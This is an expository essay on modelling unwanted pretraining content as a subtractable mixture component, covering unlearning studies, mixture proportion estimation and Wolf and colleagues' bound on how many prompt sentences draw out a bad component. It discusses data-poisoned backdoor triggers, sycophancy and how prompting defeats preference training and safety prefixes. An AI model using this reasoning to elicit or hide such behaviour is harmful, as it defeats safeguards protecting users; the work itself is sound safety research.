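# Treating unwanted pretraining content as a mixture component to be subtracted

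## What it means to call unwanted content a mixture component

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. To write, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model's probability distribution over text, P, therefore determines what the model writes and how often.

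Developers fit P to enormous collections of text, which contain racist abuse, flattery and notes on dangerous viruses alongside chemistry papers and cooking blogs. Some of this content later affects what the model can do and how it behaves. Because the text is a mixture, one might treat P as a mixture too, and ask whether the unwanted component can be subtracted while leaving the rest unchanged. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to determine whether the subtraction is possible in a trained neural network, and the answer may differ between a fact about a virus and a habit of flattery.

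### How a model comes by its distribution

The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights and are unrelated to the weight of a mixture component, discussed below. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean text. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which continues any text it receives with text that resembles its training data.

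Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to users' questions. In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, judge which of several answers is better, and training makes answers like the better ones more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training recipe for one family of models, including the proportions of the data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the next stage used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Web pages supplied 76.1 percent of the pretraining tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, computer code 6.89 percent and mathematical web pages 2.56 percent. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04 percent. To choose these shares, the team trained many small models on different blends and used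 the results to predict which blend would score best. It repeated some material to reach the target, so 137 billion tokens of code in the raw pool became 409 billion in the final mix. Classifiers also sorted the web pages into 24 topics, including "Adult Content", and 20 levels of quality. Developers can enlarge, shrink or discard any of the resulting 480 labelled bins.

### One formula, two claims

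Labelled bins are all that the mixture formula needs. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derive it in a few lines. Give every source of text its own distribution Pᵢ and its share wᵢ of the corpus, so that P = Σ wᵢPᵢ. Sort the sources into an unwanted pile and a wanted pile. Add up the shares in the unwanted pile and call the total α. Average the distributions in that pile, counting each in proportion to wᵢ/α, and call the result H. The same procedure on the wanted pile, whose shares add up to 1−α, gives G. Then

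P = αH + (1−α)G.

A distribution of this form is a mixture, H and G are its components, and α is the weight of H without a prompt. A prompt can change that weight a great deal. Rearranging the formula gives the ideal subtraction, G = (P − αH)/(1−α). Average scores combine with the same weights as the distributions. Suppose a judge rates every sentence from −1 for vile to +1 for admirable, H averages −0.8, G averages 0.6 and α is 0.03. P then averages 0.558, and a perfect subtraction raises the average to 0.6.

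This formula can express two different claims. The first is that the training corpus is a weighted sum of an unwanted part and a wanted part. This is true of any corpus once someone has labelled its documents, however arbitrary the labels. For example, splitting the documents by whether their word count is odd or even gives a valid H and G.

The other claim is that one part of the network's weights is responsible for H and another for G, and that an engineer can remove one while the other keeps working. This is a hypothesis about learning, and the derivation doesn't support it because it doesn't involve weights or layers. The derivation also assumes that the trained model faithfully reproduces the corpus statistics, which is roughly true of a base model but less so after fine-tuning. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) points out that many different factorizations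 yield the same distribution, so P alone doesn't determine the right way to split it.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no natural way" to extract the true components from a model. For their experiments, they fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for H. They did find that positive and negative statements form clusters in the internal representations of Llama models. This is mildly encouraging, but a visible difference between two kinds of input is far from being a removable part of the model.

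A small example shows how the claim about the data can hold while the claim about the network fails. A corpus contains 1,000 documents of equal length. One is a page from a household safety leaflet. It names two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and explains the reaction so that people will keep them apart. Ten other documents are instructions for poisoning someone with the same gas. If those ten are labelled H and the other 990, including the leaflet page, are labelled G, the weight α is 0.01 and the formula is exact.

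The cleanest way to remove H is to delete the ten documents and retrain from scratch. The new model is still trained on the leaflet, so it can still state which products react and what they give off. Treating the leaflet as unwanted too would remove this fact, but it would also remove the warning. Trying to remove H from the already trained model has the same problem, because both kinds of document taught the network the same association between the chemicals, and the weights that store it are probably used for both the warning and the poisoning.

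Researchers have worried that harmful chemistry is hard to separate from harmless chemistry. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), a model that has lost a specific synthesis route may rebuild it by recombining the harmless chemistry it kept. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) questions the labels "harmful" and "harmless" themselves, because laboratory work and drug trials establish whether a molecule is safe for people, and what someone does with a model's answer happens outside the model. On that view, however carefully documents were sorted, no set of them would contain all the harm and nothing else.

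Kale and Harris (2026) tested this in *ConceptGuard* with 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts such as cybersecurity and disinformation. Each pair used one concept once harmfully and once benignly. The harmful texts formed the forget set, which a model is meant to lose, and the benign texts formed the retain set, which it is meant to keep. They fine-tuned models on both sets and then tried four methods of removing the harmful material. One was gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set while ordinary training continues on the retain set. In a model with 3 billion weights, the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.12 on harmful questions. On benign questions it fell from 0.70 to 0.09, below the 0.18 the model had scored before it saw any of this material. Overlap in wording is a crude measure, because a correct answer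 in different words would score badly. Still, gradient ascent removed the benign material along with the harmful, even though the labels were clean and the two sets were equal in number.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same family of methods is effective when the target is largely unrelated to other content, as with the biographies of invented authors in one popular benchmark. On dual-use subjects, the updates also affect related benign tasks.

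This problem is usually called entanglement. Removing the unwanted behaviour also changes wanted behaviour because both depend on the same data or the same internal machinery. Both causes apply in the leaflet example. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data fixed and varied the machinery. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set at about 3.7 percent of the tokens, so H, G and α were identical for all six. The models differed in the share of training, from none to all in steps of 20 percent, during which biology articles could change only a small reserved group of weights. The larger this share, the further apart the model's internal representations of biology and of other text were.

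The three researchers then applied the same three removal methods to every model and compared the damage at an equal level of forgetting. Under two of the methods, the models with the best-separated representations lost about a quarter as much on the retained text as the ordinary model did. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold, with overlapping error bars. These models are very small, and the altered training may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. But the data were the same for every model and so cannot explain the difference, which means that labelling the parts of a mixture does not settle how separable the trained network will be.

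Networks keep some trace of the proportions they trained on. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trained many tiny models on varying blends of Shakespeare, simple stories and Wikipedia, then taught a second network to predict each blend from the weights alone, which it did fairly well. But the proportions are a property of the whole model, so knowing them doesn't show which part of the model to remove. The proportions in the data also need not match those in the learned representation. In the small word-learning models of *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a component that accounts for 85 percent of the language can end up with a much smaller or larger share of what the model learns.

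### Three kinds of unwanted content

Harmful knowledge consists of facts and procedures that help someone do serious damage, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses publicly available biology that overlaps with what a bioweapons maker would need as a stand-in for it. Such knowledge is precise and appears in a fairly small set of documents.

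Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by praising weak work or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. It is a behavior rather than a body of facts, and agreeable talk appears throughout ordinary human writing, so a developer cannot simply pick out the sycophancy documents. Even a deliberate attempt to contain it can fail. In one experiment, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trained a model with a special label meant to absorb sycophancy, but the model became sycophantic even without the label in the prompt.

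A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. An attacker can plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data. Here H is tiny and sharply defined, at least for the attacker, though the defender may not know it exists.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering the training data works against precise knowledge but much less well against propensities such as toxicity, which a model can display without any particular knowledge. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects both capabilities and propensities, so it would be premature to give up on changing propensities through the data.

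### Where to subtract, and how to judge the result

The most direct place to remove the unwanted component is the training data. Deleting the unwanted documents before training sets α to zero, and the model then fits G without any subtraction. However, someone must identify those documents, and a finished model must be retrained. If the documents aren't labelled, researchers can use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of the trained model.

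One can also adjust the output probabilities, which comes closest to computing (P − αH)/(1−α) literally. This requires an estimate of H, for instance from a second model fine-tuned to misbehave. UNDIAL, a related method and one of the four that Kale and Harris tested, trains a model towards its own output distribution, adjusted to make harmful tokens less likely.

Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes a text. An engineer can push the model away from a behaviour by adding a vector to the activations at each use, without changing the weights. Alternatively, a training method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning steers the activations on harmful text towards random directions while holding those on benign text in place.

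That method adjusts weights, so the boundary between it and the last place, the weights themselves, is blurry. Gradient ascent and setting a group of weights to zero both belong in that last place. Machine unlearning is the general name for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. In mixture terms, the forget set is a sample from H and the retain set is a sample from G. Developers usually want to remove more than the sample. If a model can no longer recite the forget set but still gives the same instructions in other words, it retains what they wanted to remove.

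Three tests apply to all of these methods, and it is easy to pass just one of them. For example, a model that outputs gibberish has lost every harmful ability, but it has lost the useful ones too. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions may preserve all its useful skills without removing the dangerous ones.

A removal is selective if it leaves wanted abilities unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues test this with a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They score 53 subjects far from the filtered text separately from high-school and college biology. The subjects close to the filtered text are the stricter test. When Wybitul and colleagues removed biology, performance fell more on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment than on the rest of the encyclopedia.

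Completeness requires that the unwanted ability or habit is absent, even when the prompt supplies examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by putting 16 worked questions and answers before the real question. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes a stricter ideal, in which the behaviour stays absent under attacks designed to extract it and in unfamiliar settings, such as a foreign language.

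Durability requires that the unwanted ability does not return quickly under further training. The interim report mentions only small amounts of fine-tuning, but O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text from a separate, existing dataset. They also fine-tuned on unrelated text, because ordinary customers do that without bad intent and it can still undo a safeguard. Enough training will teach a capable network almost anything, so the speed of recovery has to be compared with a baseline. The natural baseline is a model that was never trained on the forget set, like the retain-only model that Kale and Harris trained as a reference for their benchmark. If the treated model regains the ability much faster than the baseline model learns it, the removal was incomplete.

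## When a component can be identified and subtracted

The ideal subtraction, G = (P − αH)/(1−α), requires both H and α. A developer may have a few thousand examples of the unwanted text and a huge unsorted corpus that contains more of it. The examples give an estimate of H and the corpus gives an estimate of P, but neither directly gives α or G. Statisticians call the problem of estimating α from two such samples mixture proportion estimation. Part of the theory comes from *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016), which was motivated by a problem in nuclear physics. Neutron detectors also respond to gamma rays, so even a laboratory can hardly collect a pure sample of either particle.

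### The largest share of H that P can hold

Suppose a corpus has three kinds of sentence: 60 percent are everyday sentences, 30 percent are general remarks about cleaning products, and 10 percent are hazard sentences stating which products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Then P = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The unwanted text consists of poisoning instructions, which focus on the gas, so H = (0.10, 0.40, 0.50). The developer doesn't know α but can easily try some values.

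| α | Remainder (P − αH)/(1−α) | Valid distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | Yes |
| 0.1 | (0.656, 0.289, 0.056) | Yes |
| 0.2 | (0.725, 0.275, 0) | Yes |
| 0.3 | (0.814, 0.257, −0.071) | No |

At α = 0.2, the probability of hazard sentences falls to zero, and any larger value makes it negative. The largest α for which P − αH is nowhere negative is the maximal mixture proportion, written α* here. *Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing Under Contaminated Likelihoods* (Wei and Varshney, 2014) uses this term. α* equals the smallest ratio of P to H across the kinds of sentence. The ratios here are 6, 0.75 and 0.2, so α* = 0.2.

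Real text comes in too many kinds to list, so researchers use a classifier instead. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) summarizes one such method. The classifier scores each text by how closely it resembles the known component. For each threshold, the method divides the share of the mixture that scores above it by the share of the known examples that do, and it keeps the lowest ratio. A threshold that only hazard sentences pass gives a ratio of 0.10/0.50, which is again 0.2.

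Every α from 0 to 0.2 leaves a valid distribution, and no amount of further data from P and H can determine which α is correct. This range includes α = 0, where the corpus contains no unwanted text. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general reason. In any valid split, we can move some of H's share into the remainder and call the sum the wanted part without changing P.

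### Irreducibility

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) removed the ambiguity with an assumption that later work calls irreducibility. G is irreducible with respect to H if it contains no share of H, meaning that G cannot be written as a mixture γH + (1−γ)J, where γ > 0 and J is a probability distribution.

The argument that this fixes the answer is short. The true α cannot exceed α*, because the remainder would turn negative. Suppose it is smaller, and let G* be the remainder at α*. Then αH + (1−α)G and α*H + (1−α*)G* are both equal to P. Setting them equal and solving for G gives

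G = [(α* − α)H + (1 − α*)G*]/(1 − α).

So if α < α*, G contains H with a positive share of (α* − α)/(1 − α), which irreducibility forbids. The only value left is α = α*, which gives G = G*. G* is irreducible because if it contained any H, we could have subtracted more. There is therefore exactly one irreducible answer if P and H differ. In the example, it is α = 0.2 and G = (0.725, 0.275, 0). The remainder at α = 0.1 is not irreducible because one ninth of it is H.

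Now suppose the wanted text includes a safety manual, which contains hazard sentences too. The true α is 0.1 and the true G is (0.656, 0.289, 0.056). A method that relies on irreducibility still returns 0.2. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give the size of the error:

α* = α + (1−α)γ,

where γ is the maximal proportion of H in G. Here that is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Half of what the developer subtracts was wanted text, and every hazard sentence in the manual goes with it. No probability turns negative to give the mistake away, and a larger sample only makes the method more certain of the wrong number.

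Zhu and colleagues give real examples of this, such as the gamma rays from caesium-137, whose energies overlap with those of ordinary background radiation. They solve the problem by using a little outside knowledge about the region of overlap. If someone traces a sample of hazard sentences back to their sources and finds that half come from poisoning instructions, then α is that half times the ratio of P to H for hazard sentences, or 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This is the correct value, and finding it required labels only for hazard sentences.

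Some researchers simply assume that they know the mixture proportion, according to *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025). Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, note that most existing methods still depend on irreducibility, which is generally difficult to verify. They instead assume that two features of the data are independent within a component. Mixing usually creates a correlation between the features, so one can search for the weight at which subtraction removes it. Unlike irreducibility, this assumption can be tested on the mixed data. They observe that text classifiers often treat features as independent in this way, but classifiers do so for convenience in tasks such as spam filtering. In prose, the choice of one word affects the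 next, and it is not obvious which two features of a document would meet the assumption.

### Two contaminated piles

Often there is no pure sample of H either. A filter sorts a corpus into a flagged pile F and a kept pile K, and it makes mistakes in both directions:

F = (1−a)H + aG

K = (1−b)G + bH.

The developer can sample F and K but doesn't know a, b, H or G. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2016 that F and K determine all four under two conditions. One is that a + b is less than 1, meaning roughly that most labels are right on average. Without it, someone could swap the names of H and G and get an equally good solution. The other is mutual irreducibility: G contains no share of H, and H contains no share of G. Let s be the maximal proportion of K in F, and t the maximal proportion of F in K. Then

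a = s(1−t)/(1−st) and b = t(1−s)/(1−st).

For instance, let F = (0.145, 0.391, 0.464) and K = (0.6525, 0.2895, 0.058), with the same kinds of sentence as before. Everyday sentences have the smallest ratio of F to K, so s is 0.222. Hazard sentences have the smallest ratio of K to F, so t is 0.125. The formulas give a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and solving the two equations with these values recovers G = (0.725, 0.275, 0) and H = (0, 0.42, 0.58).

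This H contains no everyday sentences, whereas the original H had 10 percent. The original H does not meet the condition, because about 14 percent of it is G. If the filter had mixed the original H into both piles, the method would still have returned (0, 0.42, 0.58). Blanchard and colleagues show that any two different piles have exactly one mutually irreducible solution, and that this solution has the most label noise and the greatest distance between H and G. They call this maximal denoising. The method therefore always produces an answer, whether or not the true H and G meet the condition.

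They also defend mutual irreducibility as the natural condition. Any procedure that handles every pair of piles, treats the two alike, responds smoothly to changes in the error rates and leaves clean sources unchanged must arrive at the mutually irreducible solution. Two years earlier, Wei and Varshney had called the condition restrictive in discussing previous versions of this theory. They argued that real distributions are unlikely to satisfy it, and that even two bell curves of different widths do not. They start with the whole range of possible error rates, narrow it with outside knowledge such as historical rates, and choose the decision rule that does best in the worst remaining case. This approach seems safer for dual-use text, where overlap is normal.

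The theorem also assumes random label noise, in which the wanted documents in the flagged pile are a fair sample of all wanted documents. This assumption is harder to accept for language, because a content filter flags safety leaflets far more often than soup recipes. The wanted part of F is therefore mostly leaflets, and the two equations no longer describe the piles.

### What overlap means for text

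Language researchers have met this problem in topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. Many of the methods with proven guarantees need every topic to have at least one word that occurs in no other topic. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2019) shows that, for a finite vocabulary, this condition is equivalent to the paper's extension of irreducibility to many components. *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models* (Katz-Samuels and Scott, 2018) concludes that if no component is a weighted combination of the others, recovering them requires at least as many differently mixed samples as there are components. It also notes that components can span exactly the same range of values and still be separable, as with bell curves of equal width and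 different centres. Separability depends on whether the ratio of G to H gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere.

Dual-use knowledge can appear in both components. Poisoning instructions and safety leaflets, for example, share the sentence that names the reaction, so the ratio stays well above zero on that sentence. But the instructions may also contain sentences that no leaflet would, such as advice on hiding the gas from the victim. If so, G is irreducible with respect to H and the developer can identify α. Even the correct subtraction leaves the leaflets in place, and they still name the reaction, so identifying the component does not remove the knowledge.

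Sycophantic and wanted documents overlap almost entirely in tone, because almost any flattering sentence could also appear in a sincere letter. Suppose 40 percent of sentences in sycophantic documents are flattering, compared with 10 percent in wanted ones. The smallest ratio of G to H is then 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If the true α is 0.1, a method that judges single sentences would estimate it as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.325, which is more than three times the true value.

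Longer passages help. If sentences were independent, a document of ten flattering sentences would be about a million times less likely in wanted text than in sycophantic text, so G is very nearly irreducible at the level of documents. However, only about one sycophantic document in 10,000 would be flattering throughout, so the sample would have to be enormous to include any. Sentences also aren't independent, since some wanted documents, such as letters of congratulation, are flattering from start to finish. Even a perfect subtraction would leave flattery in 10 percent of sentences, the rate in wanted text, so it could reduce a model's agreeableness only to the level of its wanted sources.

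A secret trigger phrase is the easy case in theory. If every poisoned document contains an odd string that occurs nowhere else, H and G have no text in common, both are irreducible with respect to each other, and α is the share of documents with the string. But the defender usually has no example of H. The best substitute is a clean sample of G, perhaps a copy of the corpus from before the attack. Blanchard and colleagues studied this setting in 2010, with a known ordinary component and unknown novelties. They found that a sample can establish with high confidence that novelties are present, but not that they are absent, because novelties can be arbitrarily hard to tell from ordinary data. The only upper limit on their share that holds for all distributions is the trivial one of 100 percent. The proof does not apply when there are finitely many possible observations, as with documents of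 limited length, but there are so many possible documents that this exception is of little practical help.

### What document labels add

Reliable labels remove most of these difficulties. When someone has marked every document as wanted or unwanted, α can be found by counting, H is the set of documents marked unwanted, and irreducibility no longer matters. The safety manual stays in the data because it is labeled as part of G. The developer can delete H and retrain, as in the experiments on filtering harmful knowledge.

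Deletion takes the data to G and no further. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, worked out what it costs to go beyond that. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise of a reader who expects one distribution and meets text from another. Let D be the surprise that unwanted text causes a reader who expects G. Data that match G reach a distance of D from the unwanted text at no cost. To reach a larger distance r, one must accept a distance of at least

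(√r − √D)²

from the wanted text. If D is 4, a distance of 4 is free. If D is 1, because the two kinds of text are more alike, the same distance costs 1. The formula is exact only for bell curves with a common spread, though Allouah and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a broader family of distributions.

Even when a document is correctly labeled and removed, a network may learn some of its content from the documents that remain. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) cites evidence that language models can still reproduce passages from a removed document because overlapping text appears elsewhere in the corpus.

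Some evidence suggests that a network can learn to leave out a component that is only partly labelled. *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (2025) trained image generators on an unsorted collection plus a set of labelled sensitive images. Across eight dataset patterns, the generators produced a higher share of non-sensitive images and scored no worse on a standard measure of image quality. Because the method changes the training, it gives little support to the idea of subtracting H from a finished model's outputs.

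Such a subtraction is exact only if the formula holds for networks as well as for documents. For every possible text, the probability from a network trained on the whole corpus would have to equal the weighted sum of the probabilities from a network trained on H alone and one trained on G alone. A program that only memorized frequencies would satisfy this, but a network generalizes to text that nobody has written. The network trained on everything might combine the chemistry in the leaflets with the methods of concealment in the instructions and write a passage that both of the other networks give a very low probability. Subtracting αH would then barely lower the probability of that passage.

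## Why giving a component less weight does not remove it

A developer who underestimates α subtracts too little and leaves some of H in the model. Preference training doesn't attempt a subtraction and only makes unwanted answers rarer. If the model is still a mixture afterwards, H's weight is smaller but still above zero. People who send ordinary requests will rarely see the unwanted behaviour, but α is the weight before the model has read a prompt, and a prompt can quickly raise H's weight.

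### How a prompt changes the weights

The formula P = αH + (1−α)G applies to whole passages. Each passage comes from one component from beginning to end, so its opening sentences are evidence about which component that is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds of H after a prompt s:

odds of H = α/(1−α) × H(s)/G(s).

Here α/(1−α) is the prior odds, and the likelihood ratio H(s)/G(s) is how many times more probable the prompt is under H than under G. For a prompt of several sentences, this ratio is the product of the ratios for each sentence, each computed given the sentences before it. The model then continues the text as a mixture of the same two components with the new weights.

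Suppose H's initial weight, α, is 0.001 and every sentence of the prompt is ten times more probable under H than under G. The odds of H against G start at 1 to 999. They are about even after three sentences, at 1,000 to 999, and after five they are 100,000 to 999, so H has about 99 percent of the weight. If further training cuts α to 0.000001, H reaches about 99 percent after eight sentences instead of five.

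| Sentences read | Weight of H if α = 0.001 | Weight of H if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.999% | 99% |

Each sentence an attacker writes cancels a tenfold reduction in H's weight, so making H a thousand times rarer requires only three more sentences. To force an attacker to write a thousand sentences, the developer would have to reduce α to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If α is exactly zero, no number of sentences can raise the odds of H above zero, which is the theoretical appeal of models that never saw the unwanted data.

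The ratio depends on the kind of content. In the earlier sycophancy example, a flattering sentence has a ratio of 0.40/0.10, or 4, and any other sentence has a ratio of 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. If α is 0.001 and sentences are independent, five flattering sentences in a row raise the weight of H to about 50 percent. Typical text from the sycophantic documents takes about 22 sentences to reach the same weight, because only some of its sentences are flattering. If a backdoor's trigger occurs only in poisoned documents, its ratio is infinite, and a single occurrence raises the weight of H to 100 percent, however small α is.

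A prompt can bring the weight of H as close to 100 percent as one likes only if H(s)/G(s) has no upper limit. This is equivalent to irreducibility, which means that G contains no share of H. The components that a developer can identify exactly are therefore the ones that a prompt can bring out completely. If the ratio does have a limit, say 1,000, then an α of 0.000001 holds the weight of H to about 0.1 percent under any prompt. But this is no real protection, because the limit means that G is itself 0.1 percent H. Moving that share from G to H removes the limit.

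### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf and colleagues built this reasoning into a general framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. Their main theorem does not need the same ratio for every sentence. It has four premises:

1. Every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question, between −1 and +1, and the model's score is the average.
2. The model's distribution over passages is a mixture αH + (1−α)G, with α above zero.
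3. H and G remain distinguishable. In text drawn from H, each new sentence adds more than β, on average, to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, however long the text already is. A ratio of 10 per sentence corresponds to a β of 2.3.
4. H stays bad under every prompt. Whatever comes before, the average score of its next sentence is no higher than some negative number, such as −0.8.

Then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the score of the whole model below −0.8 + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

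(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The log-likelihood ratio of n sentences drawn from H averages more than nβ, so at least one such passage has a log-likelihood ratio above nβ. With that passage as the prompt, the odds of G are below e^(−nβ)/α, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. All scores lie between −1 and +1, so the model's score differs from H's by at most twice the remaining weight of G. H scores −0.8 or worse, so a large enough n brings the model's score below −0.8 + ε.

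With β at 2.3, α at 0.001 and ε at 0.1, the bound is 4.6, so five sentences are enough to bring the score below −0.7. Lowering α to 0.000001 raises the bound to 7.6, which again adds three sentences. α appears only inside a logarithm, whereas β divides the whole expression. A training method that made H rarer but easier to distinguish from G could therefore leave the model more exposed than before.

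Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to some common defences. A developer may place a fixed text that encourages good behaviour before every prompt. This text counts as evidence for G, so the attacker has to add text roughly in proportion to its length. The model's own well-behaved replies have the same effect in a conversation, so an attacker who starts too gently has to write more in total. Another defence is to generate several answers and show only the best. An answer from H is then shown only if every answer comes from H, but generating k answers adds only (log k)/β to the bound. With β at 2.3, choosing the best of 100 answers means the attacker has to write two more sentences.

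The theorem guarantees only that one such prompt exists, which would matter little if nobody could find it. A further result shows that most sufficiently long passages drawn from H will work, provided that the logarithm of the ratio does not vary too much between passages. An attacker who can imitate text from H therefore doesn't need to search for a rare string.

### The estimates for Llama 2

The experiments used the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which had been through preference training. The badly behaved copy described earlier stood in for H. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so the numbers illustrate the theory more than they describe today's systems.

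Wolf and colleagues drew prompts from this copy and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its continuations and those of the chat model. The divergence fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences and then approached zero, as the theory predicts when H takes over. Across two behaviours, they estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Their estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20. For agreeableness, dividing log 1/α by β gave three sentences. When they sorted the chat model's answers into good and bad by hand, they found that the answers turned bad after a similar number of sentences. A default text encouraging good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

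The base version of the same model, without preference training, gave a β of only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the value for the chat version. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training lowers α but makes the unwanted behaviour easier to distinguish. That would be a troubling trade-off, but the two models were prompted in different formats, which could account for part of the fivefold gap. The chat model's prompts separated statements with the markers that divide a user's turn from the model's, while the base model's prompts used ordinary full stops and line breaks.

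Format also mattered in another of their measurements. When the fine-tuned copy produced text with ordinary separators, its prompts did not misalign the chat model, yet the divergence between the two remained at about 20 to 30 for each further sentence. Wolf and colleagues used this pair to estimate how far apart a good and a bad component might be, but the result also bears on the mixture premise. If H is a component of P with weight α, then P(s) is at least αH(s), so the logarithm of H(s)/P(s) cannot exceed log 1/α, however long the passage is. At 20 per sentence, two sentences already exceed 30, the highest estimate of log 1/α, so this copy, at least, was not a component of the chat model at anything like the estimated weight.

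### How far the premises hold

The mixture premise is thus stronger than it looks, because it requires the model's total log loss on text from H to exceed H's own by at most log 1/α, however long the text is. Suppose a model gave every new unwanted sentence a tenth of the probability that H gives it, no matter how many came before. No α above zero would fit this model, so the theorem would not apply to it. Whether preference training can produce such a model is an empirical question.

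In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues defend using a mixture over whole passages rather than single sentences. If the model chose between H and G afresh for every sentence, the weight of H would stay at α after any prompt. Real models depend heavily on context, which favours a mixture over whole passages. This is a good reason to prefer that kind of mixture, but it doesn't show that a fine-tuned model is a mixture.

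The clustering that Wolf and colleagues found is more direct evidence. A simple classifier separated good statements from bad with an average accuracy of about 95 percent over 100 behaviours. To get from clusters to a mixture, they write a representation as the sum of a good part and a bad part. However, a network's last step applies an exponential function, which turns sums into products, whereas a mixture adds probabilities. They therefore expand the exponential into an infinite series, count the terms that contain only the bad part as H, and assign all the others to G, including those that combine both parts. Under some further conditions, H contributes substantially to the probability of a bad token. The support is still weak, because this splits the probabilities of a single next token and the theorem requires splitting the probabilities of whole passages.

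It is also unrealistic to require H to stay bad under every prompt. A document full of abuse may contain a recipe, and a model trained only on such documents would probably continue a recipe with more of the recipe. The proof uses this premise only for the prompt it constructs, so a weaker premise would be enough. A separate problem is that a model that began badly and then corrected itself would be scored as misaligned, because the theorem covers only the next sentence and the hand-sorting judged each answer by its first sentence.

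### Whether networks keep track of the source

The theory also assumes that a network revises the weights of its components according to Bayes' rule. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such revised probabilities inside small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each one on sequences from a simple random process with three to five hidden states, for which they could calculate the exact probability that an ideal observer would give each state after any sequence. They recovered these probabilities from the network's activations with a linear formula.

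In one process, several sets of probabilities gave the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens, and the network still represented them differently. But the vocabularies had only two or three tokens, and the team did not test how the network computes the probabilities. Each network also learned from a single process, so it did not have to distinguish between sources.

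Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, studied actual mixtures. In their simplest case, each training sequence recorded the flips of one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. The ideal predictor starts with equal weights for all the coins and revises them after every flip. The trained networks' average error at each position came close to the ideal predictor's, including an initial rise on a fair coin, which occurs because the first flip, whichever way it lands, makes a biased coin seem more likely.

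Riechers and colleagues argue that this follows from the training objective rather than from anything specific to transformers. To minimize its error on the next token of a mixture, a program must use the context to work out the source. They tested only sources that were in the training data, and those sources were coins, which are very different from prose.

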